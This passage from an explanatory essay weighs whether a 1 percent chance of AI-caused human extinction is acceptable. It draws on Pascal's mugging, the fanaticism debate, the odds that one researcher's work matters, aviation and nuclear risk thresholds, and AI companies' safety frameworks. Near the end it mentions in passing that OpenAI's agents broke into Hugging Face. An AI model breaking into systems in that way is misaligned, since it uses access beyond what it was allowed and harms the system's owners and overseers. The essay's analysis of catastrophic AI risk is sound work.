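Bostrom's formula is less favourable to waiting. By this formula, if a year of delay halves the risk, an immediate launch is best at a starting risk of 1 percent, and delay is worthwhile only above about 3.4 percent. One reason is that the formula assumes everyone has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. This matches an average of 40 years left to live, but it implies that 2.5 percent of people die annually, while the actual figure is about 0.76 percent.

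In Jones's model, the case for waiting is stronger if AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. With a coefficient of 2, waiting a year to halve the risk is then worthwhile whenever the starting risk is above about 0.4 percent, even though he would accept up to 4.9 percent if the alternative were never having AI. The threshold for waiting is lower because people would lose only one year of faster growth. If AI would also double life expectancy, waiting is worthwhile only above about 1.3 percent, so someone facing a 1 percent risk should go ahead.

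People who care mainly about future generations have more reason to wait. A delay exposes humanity to other existential risks for longer, but on Ord's figures those risks add less than 0.1 percentage points a year, while the first year of waiting cuts AI risk by half a percentage point. Even if AI would eliminate every other existential risk, they should wait about three years, until another year of safety work would reduce AI risk by less than the other risks add.

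Nobody knows whether a year of safety work would halve the risk, and a badly designed pause could raise it. Bostrom warns that a pause might push development into secret military programmes or towards less careful developers, or become a permanent ban. Suppose a careful developer could cut its risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent by waiting a year, but a careless rival might launch first at a risk of 2 percent. If the rival has a 20 percent chance of launching first, waiting still lowers the overall risk, to 0.8 percent. If that chance is more than one in three, waiting raises the overall risk, unless the careful developer can persuade the rival to wait as well.

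## Is worrying about 1 percent a case of Pascal's mugging?

People who think small risks of catastrophe get too much attention sometimes call worrying about them a Pascal's mugging. The name comes from a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff seems to force an absurd choice. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get it, to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated powers. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, equals 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on, with more than 7 trillion threes.

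The stranger is almost certainly lying. But suppose the chance that he is telling the truth, written out, is a decimal point, then as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying that chance by 3^^^^3 deaths still gives an expected death toll practically as large as 3^^^^3.

In Bostrom's version of the story, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His expected return is therefore 1,000 quadrillion divided by 10 quadrillion, or 100 happy days for the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

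Pascal loses his wallet because he values every extra happy day as much as the last, without limit. Whatever probability p he names, a promise of more than 1/p happy days makes the deal look good. He also names his probability before he hears the promise. Earlier in the dialogue he is more careful, giving a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would pay him 100 livres but a much lower chance of 20,000. If his probability always fell as fast as the promised reward grew, no promise would be worth handing over his wallet.

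Yudkowsky doubts this defence because 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols to write. On a common formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis is more probable the shorter its description, so the stakes can grow vastly faster than the probability shrinks. Another defence is that the stranger might be just as likely to kill people if he does get the money, but this works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly, since the slightest difference, multiplied by 3^^^^3, outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, but he couldn't satisfactorily explain why, and he worried about an AI that would simply follow the calculation.

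A Pascal's mugging doesn't require the mugger to claim magical powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), a mugger in a pub wants a pint and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it. This is much closer to how people argue for reducing existential risk.

### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) makes the mugger harder to dismiss by reaching the same kind of bet, a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, in small, attractive steps. You are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years but works only 99.9 percent of the time. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a thousandth of its current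 value.

| Swaps accepted | Happy years promised | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap multiplies the expected number of happy years by 9.99, so each one looks worth accepting. But someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

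There are only three ways to respond. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, the view that a gamble with any chance of winning, however tiny, is better than any certain good, however great, if the prize is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness. You can refuse one of the swaps, which they call timidity. Or you can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

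The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A finite number of slight falls in probability leads from certainty to any probability above zero. If some increase in the payoff always makes up for each slight fall, then by transitivity a large enough payoff at any probability above zero is at least as good as the original certain payoff.

### What each answer costs

Someone who gives up transitivity could pay a dollar for each of the 50,000 swaps, then another dollar to exchange the last ticket for the first. They would then have the ticket they started with and be $50,001 poorer. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour giving up transitivity, though they concede that the problems with the other two options are a reason to take it more seriously.

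At some point, a timid theory must reject any increase in the payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny fall in the probability. Beckstead and Thomas show why this is hard to accept with a raffle that has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred its mechanism fails and it saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the raffle has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and saves nobody if it fails. A timid theory can end up ranking this raffle no higher than the original, although each change looked like a huge improvement.

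Timidity can also make decisions depend on things that nobody can affect. If there is a limit to how good the universe can be, and happy people in distant galaxies have already brought it close to that limit, then ending extreme poverty on Earth would hardly matter. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* makes a similar objection, that it would be odd to have to research ancient Egypt before deciding whether to take a gamble today.

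The problems with fanaticism are easier to see. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of one day allowing infinitely many blissful lives. Even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value, and it still would if the malaria donation saved a billion people.

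Fanaticism also leads to trouble with the St Petersburg gamble, which has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A fanatic would therefore prefer the gamble to any prize it can pay, and would want to trade whatever they won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas add that a fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. They imagine descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, because they are almost, but not completely, certain that infinite value is impossible.

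Wilkinson accepts fanaticism anyway, because he thinks the alternatives are worse and doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another study, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons to doubt our instinct to refuse the last ticket. But they also cast doubt on the instinct that each of the devil's swaps is worth taking, since nobody can intuitively grasp the difference between 10^4,000 and 10^4,001 years. This kind of argument for fanaticism depends on that instinct.

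Someone who thinks fanaticism is probably false may still have to act as if it were true. Suppose they put 99 percent probability on value having a limit and 1 percent on it having none, and they weigh the two theories by expected value. A big enough payoff on the second theory will outweigh anything on the first. Beckstead and Thomas say this could equally be a reason not to weigh moral theories this way.

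### Limits, weights and cut-offs

The neatest defence against the mugger is to limit how valuable any outcome can be. If nothing could be worth more to Pascal than a million happy days, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of any reward is worth less to him than a hundred-thousandth of a second of happiness, so he keeps his wallet.

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) objects that a limit on total value can lead to choices that are better for nobody and worse for some people. For example, suppose everyone can either have 10 more good years for certain or share a single gamble, with a 50 percent chance that they all get 22 more years and a 50 percent chance that they all get none. If each extra year is worth as much to them as the last, they would all prefer the gamble, because it averages 11 years. But if 10 more years for everybody would bring the world close to the limit, another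 12 would add little to the total, so the certain 10 would count as the better choice. A limit on how bad things can get is also hard to believe, because another year of torture doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

A limit on value also gives no reason to ignore a 1 percent risk of extinction. If extinction would destroy most of the value that the limit allows, a 1 percent chance of it is still an expected loss of about 1 percent of that value.

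Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory instead applies a function r to the probabilities, which gives extra weight to the worse outcomes for someone who dislikes risk. A prize of value u with probability p is worth r(p) × u rather than p × u. If r(p) = p², the mugger has to promise Pascal more than 10^32 happy days instead of 10^16. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this only increases the reward the mugger has to promise, so the theory still leads to fanaticism unless value has a limit.

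The same function makes a 1 percent risk of extinction look worse. If survival is worth 1 and extinction 0, a 99 percent chance of survival is worth 0.99², or 0.9801, so extinction counts as if its probability were nearly 2 percent. Cutting the risk from 1 to 0.9 percent is also worth about twice as much as in an ordinary calculation. The risk aversion that makes people less willing to pay the mugger therefore makes them more willing to insure against extinction.

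Another approach, which goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714, is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* for treating very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because people who maximise expected utility will sometimes needlessly end up poor and close to death. Nick Smith has defended a related view. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that there are sometimes good reasons to round such probabilities down to zero.

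A simple probability cut-off fails because a likely outcome can be divided into many unlikely versions. Suppose the devil offers a 50 percent chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, so someone who ignored each of them would see no value in the offer. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that theories of this kind can't avoid depending on how people divide up the possibilities.

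Beckstead and Thomas describe an improved version, tail discounting, which ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes except to break ties. With a cut-off of one in a million, the extremes are the worst and best millionths by probability. This solves the problem with the ten happy years, but the cut-off remains strange, because a chance just below one in a million of creating 10^80 lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

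People who use cut-offs also risk losing money for nothing, and Kosonen thinks one form of this problem is a difficult challenge for them. Suppose Carla ignores probabilities below one in a million. She owns a ticket that, if a coin lands heads, will give her a 1.5 in a million chance of a fortune. Before the toss, her overall chance is 0.75 in a million, so she ignores it and pays 10 cents to swap the ticket for one that pays $1 on heads. If the coin lands heads, the chance of the fortune rises to 1.5 in a million, which is above her cut-off, so she pays another 10 cents to swap her dollar for it. She is back with her original gamble and 20 cents poorer. If the coin lands tails, she has lost 10 cents. Carla could avoid this by making a plan before the toss and sticking to it, but then she would have to turn down a gamble that she thinks is better when the time comes.

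### Where 1 percent falls

All of these theories have serious problems, and the paradox may have no good solution. But deciding whether 1 percent is too small to worry about doesn't require one, because the cut-offs people suggest are far lower.

| Probability | Where it comes from | How many times smaller than 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | The cut-off that the naturalist Buffon suggested in the 18th century | 100 |
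| 1 in 100,000 | The example of a cut-off that Beckstead and Thomas use | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | The level at or above which Lewis thinks no risk is Pascalian | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | A probability that Lewis thinks could reasonably count as Pascalian | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | Pascal's credence in Bostrom's dialogue | 100 trillion |

Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, defends the one-in-a-million threshold by pointing to precautions people already take. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that a failure causes a fatal crash is below one in a million per flight. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before takeoff. Engineers inspect buildings although perhaps one in a million collapses in a year. Astronomers search for asteroids big enough to destroy civilisation, though the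 chance of one hitting the Earth is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. Nobody calls these precautions Pascal's mugging, and a 1 percent risk is 10,000 times larger than a one-in-a-million risk. If a million flights each had a 1 percent chance of crashing, about 10,000 of them would crash.

These examples show that people don't ignore such probabilities on principle, but they don't show that people would make any sacrifice to reduce them. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff. Lewis would agree that a precaution can be a waste of money, but his point is that this depends on whether its costs exceed its expected benefits, which someone has to calculate.

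A sceptic might instead object, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the 1 percent is only a gut feeling. This is a better objection than saying that 1 percent is too small to worry about, but it justifies adjusting the estimate rather than ignoring it. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million needs a reason to divide the estimate by 10,000.

### The chance of making a difference

Even if the risk of catastrophe is large, the chance that any one person can prevent it may be tiny. An online debate in April 2026 centered on this point. Suppose an asteroid has a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and a stranger offers to deflect it by magic in return for your wallet. This is still a Pascal's mugging, because the relevant probability is the chance that paying him will save the Earth. Similarly, a 1 percent risk of AI catastrophe doesn't rule out a Pascal's mugging when someone is deciding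 whether to spend a career on AI safety.

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together cut the risk of extinction from 1 to 0.9 percent. An equal share of that reduction for each of them is:

0.001 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 10 million

This is only a tenth of Lewis's one in a million, and any one of the 10,000 people will almost certainly make no difference. But each person saves 0.0000001 × 8.2 billion, or 820 lives in expectation. If they all work for ten years and cost $200,000 a year each, the whole effort costs $20 billion, or about $2,400 for each life saved in expectation. That is about half of what it costs a malaria charity to save a life, even without counting future generations.

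The figures of 10,000 people and 0.1 percentage points are invented, and the result changes in proportion to them. If the same people cut the risk by only a hundredth as much, each would save about eight lives in expectation, at roughly $240,000 a life. It is also unrealistic to assume that everyone contributes equally, since a few people may do most of the good. Some participants in the debate thought individuals have better odds than this, because AI policy is still unsettled and most people are only a few introductions away from someone powerful.

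Work on AI safety can also backfire, for example by making a dangerous system seem safe enough to release. If someone has a 3 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2 in 10 million chance of causing one, their work reduces the risk by a net 1 in 10 million. If those two numbers are reversed, the work increases the risk by the same amount, and they should not do it. It would be hard to know whether the work raises or lowers the risk.

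### One vote, one researcher, one policy

Voters face odds like these all the time. Lewis cites an estimate that in an election with N voters, the chance of casting the deciding vote is between 1/N and 10/N. With 10 million voters, that is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. If the better party winning would be worth $1,000 to each of 15 million residents, a vote for it has an expected value of $1,500 to them in total, even at the lower chance. In a country ten times the size, the chance is a tenth as large but ten times as many people benefit, so the expected value of a vote stays about the same however small the chance gets.

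The comparison with voting gives the case for AI safety some support, but it is limited. We can estimate from past elections how often the result is close, and we know how each vote counts, whereas nobody knows how much a year of safety research lowers the risk. Voting also takes only about an hour, and many people vote to support democracy rather than to decide the result.

A cut-off gives different answers depending on whether it applies to each person's contribution or to the whole programme. Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a million. If each of the 10,000 researchers applies it to their own 1 in 10 million chance, none of them takes part, and a programme that would have saved 8.2 million lives in expectation never happens. A government that applies the same cut-off to the whole programme funds it, because the reduction in risk is 1 in 1,000. Kosonen considers the idea that people should look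 at the difference they make collectively, and discusses both justifications for it and problems with it. One difficulty is deciding who belongs to the group.

The comparison with Pascal's mugging depends partly on whether people's efforts add up. Ten thousand researchers can reduce the chance of a catastrophe more than one can. But if 10,000 people give the mugger their wallets, the chance that he has magic powers is still 1 in 10 quadrillion, because he is lying either to all of them or to none. A sceptic could say that AI safety is partly like this. If there were only a one in a billion chance that safety research could ever work, no number of researchers could raise the chance of success above one in a billion. Most sceptics think the chance is much higher than that, and someone who puts it at 10 percent should divide the 820 lives by ten.

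One version of the cut-off, called tail discounting, never ignores the researchers. It ignores very unlikely extreme outcomes but still counts small changes in the probability of other outcomes. When one more person joins the programme, the risk of extinction falls from 1 percent to 0.99999 percent. Both figures are far above one in a million, so the change counts in full. The mugger's thousand quadrillion happy days fall in the ignored tail, so Pascal has no reason to hand over his wallet. A different version ignores any situation less likely than the cut-off, including the one in which a particular researcher turns out to be decisive, and so ignores that researcher's contribution. Tail discounting seems more sensible here, because a person who would die in the catastrophe has no reason to care whether the reduction in risk came from one large effort or 10,000 small ones.

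The same question arises with choices repeated over time. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seat belt as a habit that protects against a lifetime risk of around 1 in 100. Over 40,000 trips, that is around 1 in 4 million per trip, so someone who ignored any risk below 1 in a million on each trip would never wear a seat belt.

Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* argues for maximising expected value by considering a person's decisions together. Suppose someone can either save one life for certain or take a 1 percent chance of saving 200, and faces this choice 1,000 times. Gambling every time saves 2,000 people on average, compared with 1,000 for always taking the certain option, and has only about a 3 percent chance of saving fewer than 1,000. All but the most risk-averse people would gamble every time.

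Zhao's argument works much less well for tiny probabilities. If each gamble instead had a 1 in 10 million chance of saving 20 million people, the average number saved would be the same, but someone who took it 1,000 times would have a 99.99 percent chance of saving nobody. Kosonen illustrates this with a story in which Satan offers a gamble every fifty years for a billion years, and the people who keep accepting are still almost certain never to win. The argument therefore gives more support to someone who deals with many separate 1 percent chances than to someone who devotes a career to a 1 in 10 million chance.

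The charge of mugging is strongest when the chance is so small that only counting people in the far future can justify the cost. By one estimate, a $4,000 donation to prevent pandemics has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of averting human extinction within a century. If we count only people alive today, the donation saves less than a ten-thousandth of a life in expectation, while a malaria charity could save most of one with the same money. If we count Bostrom's 10^16 future people, it saves 80 lives in expectation. Like Balfour's drinker, the donor has to trust a tiny probability and a vast population that may never exist. A government that can cut a 1 percent risk to 0.9 percent for a few billion dollars can justify the spending without relying on either.

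## What risk do other dangerous technologies accept?

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants often set a risk threshold, a level of probability and severity above which they won't accept an activity. A 1 percent chance of human extinction is far above the usual thresholds. But regulators set those thresholds for much smaller disasters, so comparing them with AI takes some care.

### Aircraft and reactors

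The most famous limit comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which advised in 1988 that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares this with limits from other industries.

The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each type of failure, not to the whole plane. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, failures of aircraft systems were thought to cause about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight-hours, and the target was less than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allowed a hundredth of that target, or one in a billion. On a ten-hour flight, all 100 together would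 then carry a risk of about 1 in a million. A 1 percent chance of crashing would be 10,000 times that.

Less serious failures are allowed to happen much more often. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, an online collection of risk limits, lists a limit of about 1 in 1,000 per flight-hour for a minor failure that causes some discomfort, a million times the limit for a catastrophic one.

The UK's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such limits, operators in many industries have to keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this rule vague and say it can stifle innovation.

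Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk, proposed a similar upper limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes his reasoning that a risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year is about what people accept in everyday life. He suggested a lower design target of 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

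Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction over the next ten years. That is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the UK's upper limit and a thousand times its lower one.

This conversion assumes the risk is spread evenly over the decade. If it all fell in one year, that year's risk would be 100 times the upper limit. The conversion also compares a single nuclear plant with a whole technology. If ten AI companies had to share one plant's limit equally, each would get a tenth of it. And it covers only catastrophes that kill people, so a permanent loss of control that left everyone alive wouldn't count.

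The most important difference is that the UK limits concern one person's death, while extinction would kill everyone. Each person's risk of dying from extinction is the same as the risk of extinction. A technology with a 1 in a million chance per year of killing all 8.2 billion people would therefore meet the lower limit for each of them, although it would cause 8,200 expected deaths a year. Many regulators have separate limits for accidents that kill a lot of people at once.

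### When one accident kills many people

Regulators can show these limits on an F/N chart. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, because a regulator who tolerates a small accident once a century won't tolerate a huge one that often. An activity is acceptable if its curve stays below the line.

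The line falls more steeply if the regulator is more concerned about large accidents. Suppose the limit for accidents that kill at least 10 people is 1 in 10,000 a year. If accidents ten times as deadly have to be ten times as rare, the limit for accidents that kill at least 100 people is 1 in 100,000 a year. A stricter regulator might require them to be a hundred times as rare, which would make the limit 1 in a million a year.

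| Deaths in one accident | Ten times rarer for ten times the deaths | A hundred times rarer for ten times the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | About 1 in 7 × 10^21 |

In the middle column, the number of deaths multiplied by the yearly limit is always 0.001, so someone who cares only about expected deaths could accept that line. Under the steeper line, a thousand deaths in one accident count as worse than a thousand separate deaths. A regulator might want this because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole town.

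The last row is an extrapolation that no regulator intended. Even the more lenient limit for killing everyone is thousands of times lower than the yearly chance, on Lewis's figures, of an asteroid impact big enough to destroy civilisation. Nobody could show that a new technology met it, for the reasons that apply to Mangano's 10^−40. The charts support making extinction much less likely than an ordinary disaster, but we can't use them to work out exactly how much less likely it should be.

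Regulators also disagree about how much risk to accept from ordinary disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For transporting dangerous substances, the UK treated a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times as strict. Someone who wants AI to look safe or dangerous could choose whichever comparison suits them. But a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is ten times even the UK's upper limit, which applies to accidents that kill only 1,000 people.

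### Would you board the plane?

People who worry about AI often ask whether you would board a plane that was as likely to crash as AI is to cause a catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a campaign page, asks whether you would join a test flight if the engineers thought there was a 14 percent chance of a crash. Most people would refuse to board even if the chance of a crash were 1 percent.

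The question is useful because "99 percent safe" sounds less reassuring when you imagine boarding a plane with those odds. It also sensibly puts the burden of proof on the airline selling tickets to show that its plane is safe, rather than on passengers to prove that it will crash.

But nobody can opt out of the risk of human extinction by staying at home, as passengers can. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has compared the race between AI companies to Russian roulette, according to Fortune (2026). Players of ordinary Russian roulette, however, risk only their own lives. People do sometimes choose to board vehicles with a 1 percent risk of death. NASA's space shuttles flew 135 missions and broke up on two of them, killing everyone aboard, a rate of about 1.5 percent. The astronauts had volunteered for that risk, which is different from imposing it on people without their consent.

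After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause and engineers can fix it, which is how flying became so safe. Nobody would be left to do this after human extinction, which makes a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI harder to accept than a 1 percent risk of a plane crash.

The worse it is to stay put, the more risk is worth accepting. A holidaymaker who refuses to board loses only a holiday, but someone stranded in Antarctica with a week's food should take a plane with a 1 percent chance of crashing if it is the only way out. If a safer plane will arrive in three days, they should wait for it. How much AI resembles the rescue plane depends on how much people would lose without it and whether waiting would make it safer.

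Airlines can estimate their risk from records of millions of flights, but, as Scribner points out, there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. A sceptic can fairly say that a stranger's bad feeling about a flight is no reason to cancel a trip. But if half the engineers who built the plane put the risk at 2 percent and the other half said it was practically zero, most people would want them to settle the disagreement before takeoff.

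Estimates of risk can depend on which experts are asked. After the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the very low ones.

### What AI companies do instead

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds could work for AI, such as a limit on how much a new model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage from cybercrime. They recommend that companies set such limits but, for now, base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards when a model acquires it. Testing whether a model has an ability is much easier than estimating how likely that ability is to lead to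 a disaster.

A risk threshold can be used to set a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that releasing a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Assessors estimate that ten groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The model may then add at most another 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance, so the capability threshold is the point at which it would double that chance. If there are actually 100 such groups, the model may add only a tenth as much to each group's chance, and a company that relied on the estimate of ten has set its capability threshold too high.

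Koessler and colleagues like risk thresholds partly because a company that states its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. But the company would also have a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each step towards a disaster.

Aviation, like AI, has some safety requirements that aren't based on a probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance, explains that the agency can't determine the probabilities for some emergency evacuation equipment because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. The FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It sets these requirements for manufacturers, while AI companies have mostly written their own.

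Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that none defined tolerable risk in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. This is like an airline regulator defining a severe crash without setting a limit on how often one may happen.

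None of the companies described a process for deciding how much risk to tolerate, and nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on that decision. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the policies promised, so a company may do more in private. They also judged a young industry by practices that older industries took decades to develop. But a company would have little reason to hide that it had consulted the public about how much risk to impose on them.

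Some of the policies also allow a company to judge its risk relative to its competitors. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which it has since replaced, said that if a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the total risk. Each company may be right that it adds little, but the rule can still be bad for all of them, because if ten companies each use it to excuse themselves, none is responsible for the total risk.

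Companies can also move a threshold when a model gets close to it. xAI's draft policy had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. xAI's Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion article in The Business Times, claims that nine of the twelve leading companies have moved their thresholds under competitive pressure.

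The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone. Khlaaf and Myers West go further, agreeing with Starr that engineers in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. They also worry that talk of extinction and an arms race leads governments to tolerate unreliable AI in weapons and power grids today. Strict limits therefore appeal to some people who find extinction by AI far-fetched, as well as to those who fear it.

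### One in 100 million

In testimony reported by PC Gamer, Russell said the human race would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argued that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, they should accept at most a 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion chance of extinction. He concluded that AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

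Those multiples correspond to a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, or about 1 percent over ten years. The heads of AI companies quoted in the same article gave estimates of 10 to 25 percent. If their estimates were for ten years, AI would exceed the limit by at least ten times as much as Russell said.

Russell's limit is lenient relative to the number of deaths. Extinction would kill millions of times as many people as a meltdown that killed 1,000, but he asks for it to be only 10 to 100 times as rare. The limit may still be too strict, because it doesn't account for what people would gain from AI. In Jones's economic model, a far higher risk is worth taking in return for faster growth and longer lives. Russell's exact figure has little support, so it is best understood as an argument that extinction should be rarer than the worst accidents regulators already plan for. According to NDTV, he has also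 asked governments to set acceptable levels for each type of harm themselves.

### Better safe than sorry?

Yoshua Bengio, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said that extinction is so bad that even a 1 percent chance of it is "not acceptable", according to Fortune. This is close to the precautionary principle. A mild version of the principle, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

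Under the mild version of the precautionary principle, governments can't dismiss the risk from AI just because nobody can measure it. They don't have to ban AI, though, since they must also weigh the downsides of any precaution. The strong version would require them to stop the development of advanced AI, because nobody can yet show that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that refuses to build nuclear plants may burn more coal, which also kills people. A regulator who withholds a drug until it is certainly safe may let patients die whom the drug could have saved. People who think the principle gives clear advice are looking at only one of the risks. A ban on AI might prevent extinction, but it might also prevent cures for diseases or a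 defence against an engineered pandemic.

*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, in Homeland Security News Wire, makes a similar complaint. It argues that once a calculation includes human extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems tolerable, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of how likely it is. This is a good reply to someone who would ban AI because extinction is merely possible. It doesn't answer Bengio, who objects to a probability of 1 percent and could consistently accept one in a billion.

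Sunstein still defends a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He would guard against the worst outcome as long as the precautions don't cost too much or create comparable dangers. A pause in AI development might pass that test more easily than a permanent ban. Suppose AI would eliminate all other existential risks, which total about 0.1 percent a year. A short pause would add little risk, but a ban that avoided a one-off 1 percent risk from AI would, in about ten years, expose humanity to just as much risk from everything else.

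## Why do the public and specialists react differently to the same number?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes both his post and a reply in which Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. According to Axios, Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

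Specialists had been quoting such odds for years. Hinton had said 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". It isn't clear why Hubinger's estimate caused an uproar when the earlier ones hadn't. Harford suggests the reason was the timing, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, or perhaps the "maniacally cheery exclamation mark" in the post.

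### What each side heard

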